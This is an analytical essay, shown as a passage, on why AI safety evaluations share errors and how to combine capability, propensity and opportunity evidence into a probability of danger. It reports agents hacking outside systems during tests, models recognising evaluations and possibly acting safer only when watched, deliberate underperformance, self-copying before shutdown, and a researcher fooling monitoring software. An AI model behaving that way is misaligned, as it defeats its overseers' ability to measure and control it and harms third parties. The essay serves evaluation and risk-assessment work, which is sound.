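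The thesis is a good rule of thumb with real exceptions, and in practice the main question is whether a source's errors repeat. Curveball could tell the same false story a hundred times. An AI evaluation has both random errors and errors that repeat. Running it again with fresh random samples can rule out a fluke, but any fault in its prompts or grader will recur.

### Press reports of OpenAI's agent incidents

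In September 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had revealed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. The disclosure followed a better-known case in which one of its agents hacked a system at the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the same six incidents on the same day. Because all three articles are based on one disclosure, they add evidence for a reader who already knows what OpenAI disclosed only where a reporter checked something independently.

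Two weeks later, Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quoted a Reuters story that cited an OpenAI blog post. In the post, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gave the same figure, also from OpenAI. The figure counts organisations notified, not incidents. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered another disclosure by the company.

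Two other articles had different origins. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) described a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) covered research in which Transluce, an outside group, found undisclosed attacks on targets including Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico.

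These eight articles therefore rest on three statements by OpenAI and two outside investigations. Even those five sources may cover some of the same incidents, because a company can disclose an incident that outsiders found first. Matching incidents by date and target before adding them up helps avoid double counting.

The strength of each of the five as evidence depends on the hypothesis. OpenAI has little reason to invent attacks by its own agents, so its disclosures are strong evidence that such attacks happened, even without outside confirmation. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI has disclosed every serious incident, since a company hiding some of them could publish the same list. The two outside investigations matter most on that question, because both found incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

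## Why AI evaluations tend to err together

Evaluations can be wrong in the same way even when nobody has copied anyone else's work. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or circumstance makes several safeguards fail at once. The best-known experiment on this problem comes from software and is much better controlled than anything available for AI.

### Separately written programs

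Some aircraft and railways use two or more programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification, on the theory that the programs will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Without discussing their work with one another, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

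The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. The gap is proportionally far wider for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 inputs when the expected number was less than one.

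Often, several students had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

Differences in difficulty are enough to produce this. Let θ be the proportion of programmers who would get a particular input wrong. Two programmers working separately both get it wrong with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives:

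P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, there would be only the first term, so their failures are dependent whenever some inputs are harder than others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that independence can't be assumed as a matter of principle. In AI evaluation, the model under test corresponds to the input, so evaluations built by separate teams will tend to fail together on the models that are hardest to judge.

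Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the students' programming had been casual and the 200-case test too weak. They said their own, stricter experiments had rarely found identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their critics had counted faults but never tested whether the failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested for independence in programs written under a stricter process, and also rejected it. I find no good answer to this in the critics' quoted remarks.

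Voting among the programs still helped. Groups of three that used the majority answer failed at an average rate of 0.004%, about 17 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### General capability

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

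Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models one number for its capability, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope. They then fitted 1,324 scores with an S-shaped curve σ that rises from 0 to 1:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this explained an average of 81% of the variance. Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension for simplicity but say that real capabilities have more. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component of borderline significance. Models score highly on it if they are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision.

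These correlations are calculated across all models, but the formulas for dependent tests need correlations within the dangerous group and within the safe group. Much of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half the variance in the main factor, and adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%.

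In an invented example, two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 because both reflect general capability, and the remaining 21% of each score's variance is independent noise. Within a group of similar models, the variance due to capability might be only a quarter as large. The correlation in that group is then 0.79/4 divided by (0.79/4 + 0.21), or 0.48. That is still high enough to make multiplying the likelihood ratios badly wrong, but nobody could have worked it out from the published 0.79 alone.

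The general factor can cause both false alarms and false reassurance. Suppose "danger" means the ability to carry out one particular kind of attack, and the evaluations are five sets of difficult technical questions. A model that is strong in general but lacks a crucial practical skill may do well on all five and wrongly appear dangerous. A weaker model with specialised training in that attack may do badly on all five and wrongly appear safe.

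### Do safety scores measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A capable model will look safe on every benchmark in a suite of this kind, for reasons that may have little to do with its behaviour.

More recent results are mixed. Sehwag and colleagues tested whether models would choose dangerous tools under pressure and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that the correlation between safety and capability can depend on how a benchmark is scored. In one of the four, R-Judge, models pick out unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge,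 when they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they were based only on how often the model recognised safe records as safe.

Another problem with the official R-Judge score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

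Wang and colleagues also show that estimates of dependence are unreliable when they come from few models. R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64 across their first seven models but +0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Half a dozen dangerous models would be a lot for an evaluator to have, but an evaluator with that many could still easily conclude that two tests complement each other when they don't.

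### Shared set-ups and reused questions

Evaluating a model requires a prompt and usually a harness, the software that gives the model tools and reads its output. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the choice of prompt and harness, and on how much computing the model can use. On the leaderboard that Zhu analysed, one operator runs every model through the same harness. This makes the scores comparable, but if a model works badly with that harness, all twelve of its scores may be too low.

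A poorly set up capability evaluation usually gives false reassurance, because the model could do more than it showed. But the direction of the error can also depend on how invalid outputs are scored. On InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, Wang and colleagues found that 39% to 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the model. An evaluator who counts invalid outputs as safe will make some models look too safe, and one who counts them as successful attacks will raise false alarms. If several evaluations use the same harness and scoring convention, they will all err in the same direction.

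Propensity evaluations can share a set-up in a less obvious way. If every scenario puts the model under extreme pressure and leaves it only one way to finish the task, a model that would behave well in ordinary use might fail them all.

Evaluations also share questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two leaderboards that both use questions from MMLU, so the two rankings agree partly because of this overlap. In Ho and colleagues' calculation, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two gives it about twice the weight without adding any data.

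When evaluation questions or answers leak into training data, the direction of the error depends on what the evaluation measures. Memorised answers inflate capability scores, which can cause a false alarm. On a safety evaluation, a model that has learned the approved answers may look safer than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being tested. If they behave more safely only during tests, the results are falsely reassuring, and this risk is especially high for a suite whose evaluations have all been public for years.

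### One grading model

Developers often use a language model to grade evaluations because human graders are slow and expensive, so even a suite with varied questions can depend on one grader. Using a different grader for each evaluation only partly solves this, because graders' errors correlate, as they did in the panels of AI judges.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

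| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and similar sizes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the models were directly related. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this similarity affects how models grade one another.

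Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would presumably choose them too. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters for grading, since a grader that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the wrong answer correct.

Suppose a grader would get 80% of the questions right by itself, and marks an answer correct whenever it matches the grader's own. A weaker model gets 60% right and misses every question that the grader misses. It gets credit for that 60%. On the 20% that both miss, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm, which adds 12 points for a score of 72%. A stronger model gets 90% right and misses only questions that the grader also misses. It gets credit for the 80% that both get right and for 60% of the 10% that both miss, for a score of 86%.

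Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Models used as graders inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and marked down models more accurate than themselves. On a capability evaluation, inflated scores can cause a false alarm, while scores that are too low can cause false reassurance. False reassurance seems more worrying to me, since a new frontier model may well be more accurate than the model grading it.

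On a propensity evaluation, a grader that shares the tested model's blind spots may fail to flag the model's misbehavior. Graders also raise false alarms, as in the earlier example of a grader that mistakes harmless talk about malware for a planned attack.

### Models that recognise tests

Using different questions, harnesses and graders does not help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes it as the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behaviour.

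*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models distinguish evaluations from real use at rates well above chance. Even the four open models in the study would pick out the evaluation about 80% of the time if given one record from an evaluation and one from real use.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute that appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published about the model. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore badly underestimate how often it recognises one, and one rate can fall while the other rises.

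Later system cards report varied results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of the transcripts of one alignment evaluation. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more voiced awareness than in prior models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

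Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a grading model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little information about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. This objection is fair, because readers can't tell whether to trust the clean results less without knowing the direction of the effect.

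Other research does not settle the direction either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which the effect of awareness varied in size and direction between models, and another in which voiced awareness often went with safer behaviour. It also cites work in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition, so a high recognition rate does not by itself mean the results are wrong.

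The main risk is false reassurance. A safe model passes a test whether or not it recognises it, but a dangerous model may pass only because it recognises it. If a dangerous model can recognise one test, it can probably recognise others. It might also do badly on purpose in a capability evaluation.

A test can also raise a false alarm if the model misbehaves only because it believes nothing in the test is real. But evaluators should be slow to dismiss an alarm for this reason. Claude Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

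### The common-cause floor

A shared fault limits how reassuring any number of clean results can be. Suppose that a proportion q of dangerous models pass every test because of one fault, such as a weak harness or the model's recognition that it is being tested. Each test catches the remaining dangerous models with probability s, independently of the others. One of those models passes a single test with probability 1 − s and all n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Adding the two groups gives:

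P(all n clean | dangerous) = q + (1 − q)(1 − s)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't change. With invented values of q = 0.3 and s = 0.8, a dangerous model passes all five tests 30% of the time. An evaluator who overlooked the shared fault would calculate 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

Some of that gap comes from overestimating how many dangerous models each test catches. Each test misses 44% of dangerous models, rather than 20%, when we include the models with the fault. The table separates this error from the error of assuming the tests are independent.

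| Tests, all clean | Independent, each misses 20% | Independent, each misses 44% | Shared fault in 30% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.5% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 1.6% | 30% |

A safe model's probability of passing every test is at most 100%, so the likelihood ratio for passing them all can't fall below q. Reducing a 10% prior to 1% requires a ratio of 1/11, so q would have to be at most about 9%, however many tests the company ran.

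Extra clean results can even count slightly against the model. Suppose each test also raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models, independently. Almost all the dangerous models that pass two tests have the fault and will never fail one. A third clean result then has a probability of 93% if the model is dangerous and 90% if it is safe, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.04. The effect is tiny and depends on taking these assumptions literally, but it shows that a third clean result gives no reassurance.

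Shared false alarms also limit the strength of evidence from positive results, just as a source's reliability limits the strength of evidence from its reports. If 5% of safe models have a harmless trait that makes them fail every test, then failing every test has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, which would raise a 1% prior probability of danger to 17%.

Reliability engineers make much the same calculation for backup equipment. In their beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components together. If each fails with probability Q, then approximately:

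P(all n fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Both fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the AI example, the shared fault accounts for 30 percentage points of each test's 44% miss rate, so β is 0.68.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past breakdowns, but AI evaluators have no such records. To show with 95% confidence that a suite misses fewer than 9% of dangerous models, they would have to run it on 32 randomly chosen dangerous models and catch every one. Supporting the figure of 0.032% in the same way would take about 9,400. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that, at very high levels of reliability, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written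 programs fail independently.

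## Danger as capability, propensity and opportunity together

A capability or propensity evaluation measures only one part of danger, and neither shows whether anyone will give the system access to a target. The calculations so far have instead treated danger as a single fact that every test is meant to detect.

### The three components

To do serious harm deliberately, an AI system needs the capability to do it, a propensity to try, and an opportunity. Opportunity depends largely on what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls affordances, the resources and openings a system's environment gives it to affect the world. For example, a model that can write a persuasive email can't send one unless someone has connected it to an email account.

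The same components apply when a person misuses an AI system, except that the propensity that matters is the user's.

| Component | The system acts by itself | A person misuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It can carry out the attack | It can give the person the help they need |
| Propensity | It tends to attempt such attacks | Some user wants to carry one out |
| Opportunity | It has the necessary access, and no safeguard stops it | The user can get the help past the safeguards and act on it |

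A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is one of its propensities, but in a misuse calculation it belongs under opportunity because it affects whether the user gets help.

If danger means that all three components are present during the period in question, the chain rule gives:

P(danger) = P(capability) × P(propensity | capability) × P(opportunity | capability and propensity)

This holds even if the components depend on one another.

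### From evidence of capability to evidence of danger

In an invented example, a system has a 50% chance of being capable of an attack and a 10% chance of having the propensity to carry one out. The two are independent and opportunity is certain, so the probability of danger is 5%. A capability test then comes back positive, with a likelihood ratio of 8 for capability. This raises the probability of capability to 8/9, or 89%, but leaves the probability of propensity at 10%. The probability of danger is therefore 8.9%.

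The correct ratio for danger is only 1.85, because many harmless systems are also capable and would test positive. Mistakenly applying the ratio of 8 to danger would give a 30% probability of danger.

To derive the general formula, write L for the likelihood ratio for capability, and w for the proportion of non-dangerous systems that are capable. All dangerous systems are capable. If the result E depends only on capability, then:

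P(E | danger) = P(E | capable)

P(E | no danger) = w × P(E | capable) + (1 − w) × P(E | not capable)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one, and then the top and bottom of the fraction by P(E | not capable), gives:

LR for danger = L / [1 + w × (L − 1)]

where w = [P(capability) − P(danger)] / [1 − P(danger)]

Here w is 0.45/0.95, or 0.474. As L grows, the likelihood ratio for danger approaches 1/w, or 2.11. Even certainty that the system is capable would raise the probability of danger to only 10%. The same formula works for propensity, with "propensity" replacing "capability" throughout.

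| Evidence | LR for the component | LR for danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test positive | 8 | 1.85 | 8.9% |
| Capability certain | no limit | 2.11 | 10% |
| Capability test negative | 0.222 | 0.35 | 1.8% |
| Propensity test positive | 8 | 5.8 | 24% |
| Propensity certain | no limit | 19 | 50% |
| Both tests positive | 8 for each | 13.7 | 42% |

A positive propensity test is stronger evidence of danger than a positive capability test because propensity is the rarer component. Few harmless systems have it, so w is small.

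A company has good reason to try to rule out capability, because proof that a system lacks it would reduce the probability of danger to zero, and danger would still be improbable if the system were proven to have it. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a system that was found, only after its release, to consistently give bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

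When both tests are positive, the likelihood ratio for danger is 13.7, far below 8 × 8 = 64. Multiplying the two tests' separate ratios for danger, 1.85 and 5.8, gives about 10.8, which slightly understates the evidence. This is because, when opportunity is certain, a harmless system that is capable must lack the propensity, so harmless systems test positive on both less often than they would if the two results were independent.

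The same capability result can carry much more weight when the danger is misuse. Suppose ten million people use a model and each has a one in a million chance of wanting to carry out the attack. Almost certainly, at least one of them wants to. If opportunity is also certain, danger depends only on capability, so the positive test keeps its full likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of danger from 50% to 89%.

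### When one component affects another

Capability and propensity may be correlated. For example, training that rewards a model for persisting with hard tasks could make it better at getting around obstacles and also more willing to get around the ones that people put there on purpose. Suppose that half of systems are capable, and that 18% of capable systems have the propensity, compared with 2% of the others. The overall rate of the propensity is 10%, but the probability of danger is 0.5 × 0.18 = 9%, not the 5% it would be if capability and propensity were independent.

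A positive capability test now raises the probability of danger to 16% and the probability of propensity from 10% to 16%. A positive propensity test raises the probability of danger to 42%, because 90% of the systems with the propensity are also capable. An evaluator who multiplied the overall rates of capability (50%) and propensity (10%) would miss these effects.

A capability score may also partly reflect propensity. A model that underperforms on purpose, for example, will score as if it lacked a capability that it has. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance.

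Capability also changes how much a propensity test can reveal. Suppose a test misses 20% of the systems that have the propensity but conceal it badly, and 80% of those that conceal it well. Suppose also that the good concealers are the same systems that can carry out the attack, and that the test clears 90% of systems without the propensity. If capability and propensity are again independent, a clean result reduces the probability of danger only from 5% to 4.7%. A company that had validated the test only on weak models would use the 20% miss rate and calculate 1.2%. Models that recognise tests make this problem worse if that skill improves with general capability.

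Deployment decisions change opportunity, sometimes without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were not running on these chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. A contractor who wanted such help would have had a better chance of getting it, even though the models were no more capable.

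The test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people shows how much access matters. Anthropic explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as it normally did for hacking tests, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI no longer enables access by default. That removes an opportunity, but a model with the same propensity could still attack people wherever else it has access.

Developers don't fully control access either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. In that case, P(opportunity | capability and propensity) would be higher than P(opportunity).

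### Accidents and alternative routes

The three-part product is a poor model of accidental harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A model with no propensity to attack real targets could still cause harm this way, yet multiplying by that propensity would put the risk at zero.

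One solution is to define propensity by what a system does instead of what it intends, so that a tendency to keep attacking after signs that the target is real would count as propensity. Another is to add accidents as a separate route to harm.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 does. Such a disaster is at least as probable as its most likely route. With eight routes of 1% each, the total probability is 8% if no two can happen together, 7.7% if they are independent, and 1% if they always happen together. Someone who analyses one route carefully but ignores the other seven could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

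The components can also substitute for one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow capability can matter greatly when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may be enough in a suitable workflow. Danger therefore doesn't begin at a single level of capability, because the level needed depends on the system's access.

### Carlsmith's estimate

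*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith divides this risk into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

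| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
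| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. He called his numbers unstable, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises.

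The first premise is mainly about capability, so, like the capability test, it can raise the total only by a limited amount. A reader who became certain of it and changed no other estimate would raise the total to just 5.1%/0.65 = 7.9%. The total would exceed 10% only if at least one later premise became more probable or the risk from outside the argument grew.

People often object that arguments with many stages produce estimates that are too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump's win can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method easily produces low numbers, since six stages at 50% each multiply to 1.6%. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had multiplied five stages of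 an argument for AI doom, notes that even if each stage has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three.

Carlsmith discusses three ways in which this could bias his own estimate:

- People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
- They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total.
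- The conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

An invented example shows how large the error from correlation could be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The third and fifth premises each have a probability of 70% if it is hard and 10% if it is easy, so each averages 40%, as in Carlsmith's table. But if the third premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the probability of the fifth premise to 62.5%. Using that figure instead of 40% raises the total from 5.1% to 8%. This correction applies only if someone mistook the 40% average for the conditional probability. Carlsmith says his 40% is already conditional, but nobody can check whether he fully accounted for the condition when he estimated it.

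To test whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as an argument that things will go well. He admits that these checks are weak because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, which makes the agreement a bit like that of several reports from one source.

Carlsmith accepts that his six-premise figure is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also thinks that short arguments can hide how many things have to go wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each.

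The objection is best taken as a warning about the inputs. The multiplication is correct whenever each probability is conditional on the premises before it, and a written list of premises at least lets a critic replace one number and recalculate.

### The conjunction problem in court

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen found a related puzzle in law. In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to prove each element of a claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each element is more likely true than not. Suppose a claim has two independent elements, say that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and the evidence makes each 70% probable. The plaintiff has proved both elements, but the probability that both are true is only 49%.

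The conjunction problem was one of six arguments in Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable* against analysing legal proof with ordinary probability. Cohen later defended all six against a critic in *On Analyzing the Standards of Forensic Evidence*. He proposed a separate system of "inductive probability" to avoid the paradoxes, as *Cohen on Inductive Probability and the Law of Evidence* explains. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018) consider the conjunction problem one of three difficulties to resolve before building a general probabilistic model of legal evidence, in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*.

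Dependence makes the problem less severe. If proof of carelessness raises the probability of causation to 90%, the probability of both is 63%. But a claim with many elements can still pass on each one and fail as a whole. Cohen's example shows that a standard for each element differs from a standard for the whole claim, but it doesn't show that the multiplication is wrong.

A company that judges capability, propensity and opportunity separately can overestimate or underestimate the danger. If each has a 60% probability given the ones before it, each is more likely than not, but the probability of danger is 22%. If the probabilities are instead 40%, 40% and 90%, a reviewer might report that neither capability nor propensity has been established. The probability of danger is still 14%, which could be far above what the company is willing to accept. Since the harm depends on all three, the company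 should apply its limit to the product of their probabilities.

### How risk reports use the components

Anthropic's risk reports argue from these components but rarely give numbers. The *2025 pilot risk report* presented evidence about Claude Opus 4's capabilities and propensities, then examined possible pathways to catastrophe. The evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harm from one-off actions. This is sensible, because limited capability protects only against attacks that require more capability than the model has.

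Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. But Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. It judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more formal. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's explanation of it, the report considers eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers. It separates misalignment Anthropic knows about from unknown misalignment, which might appear everywhere or only in particular contexts. The risk from each is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it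 could do, and how likely safeguards are to fail.

Many of the report's claims depend on its claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little sabotage. Otherwise, several of the low factors could be too low at once.

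Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it has them, the probability of severe hidden misalignment is 20% and safeguards fail 50% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 1% and 5%. Averaged over both cases, the probability of misalignment is 2.9% and the probability of safeguard failure is 9.5%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.28%, but the correct probability that both happen is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1.05%, nearly four times as high. These numbers are invented, but this correction is needed whenever a risk report multiplies factors that rest on a shared assumption. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that the model has stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

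The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from very low to low. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking evaluations.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, and grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised it as concluding that models at all four companies now have the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR itself said, more cautiously, that the agents plausibly could start one.

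METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test that bears on opportunity. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately, however, if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring this way, because they would have to plan without leaving such a trail. The gaps in monitoring are therefore an opportunity only for a model that is capable enough to exploit them covertly.

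Evidence can also bear on capability, propensity and opportunity together. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the subclaims weak. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence against all three being present at once, and using it doesn't require estimating each one correctly. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, where a model has different access and the damage might not show for months.

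Outside reviews differ in how much new evidence they can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. A review based only on the developer's report can find faults in the argument, but any error in Anthropic's measurements of capability or propensity will carry over into the review.

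## Computing one posterior from an evaluation suite

Most evaluation suites mix capability tests with propensity tests, and tests of the same component tend to share errors. To get one probability of danger from such a suite, an evaluator can work in this order:

1. Define the danger as an outcome within a period, and give each component a prior probability.
2. Assign each test to the component it measures.
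3. Draw the components, the shared causes of error and the test results as a Bayesian network.
4. Set each test's error rates and the strength of each dependence.
5. Compute a joint likelihood ratio for each group of tests that measure the same component.
6. Update each component and combine them into a probability of danger.
7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible values for the uncertain inputs.

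Assigning tests to components can be hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits of how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. Several models scored 0 on a scenario in which they could have copied themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. The transcripts showed that they never considered doing so, because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. Those zeros partly measure capability, so a more perceptive model with the same inclinations might have scored higher.

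One frontier model judged all 320 of these audits for each model, so the network needs a node for the judge's mistakes, with an arrow to every result. The evaluators dropped any audit in which the judge thought the model knew it was in a test, but models may have recognised other tests without the judge noticing, so the network also needs a node for test recognition.

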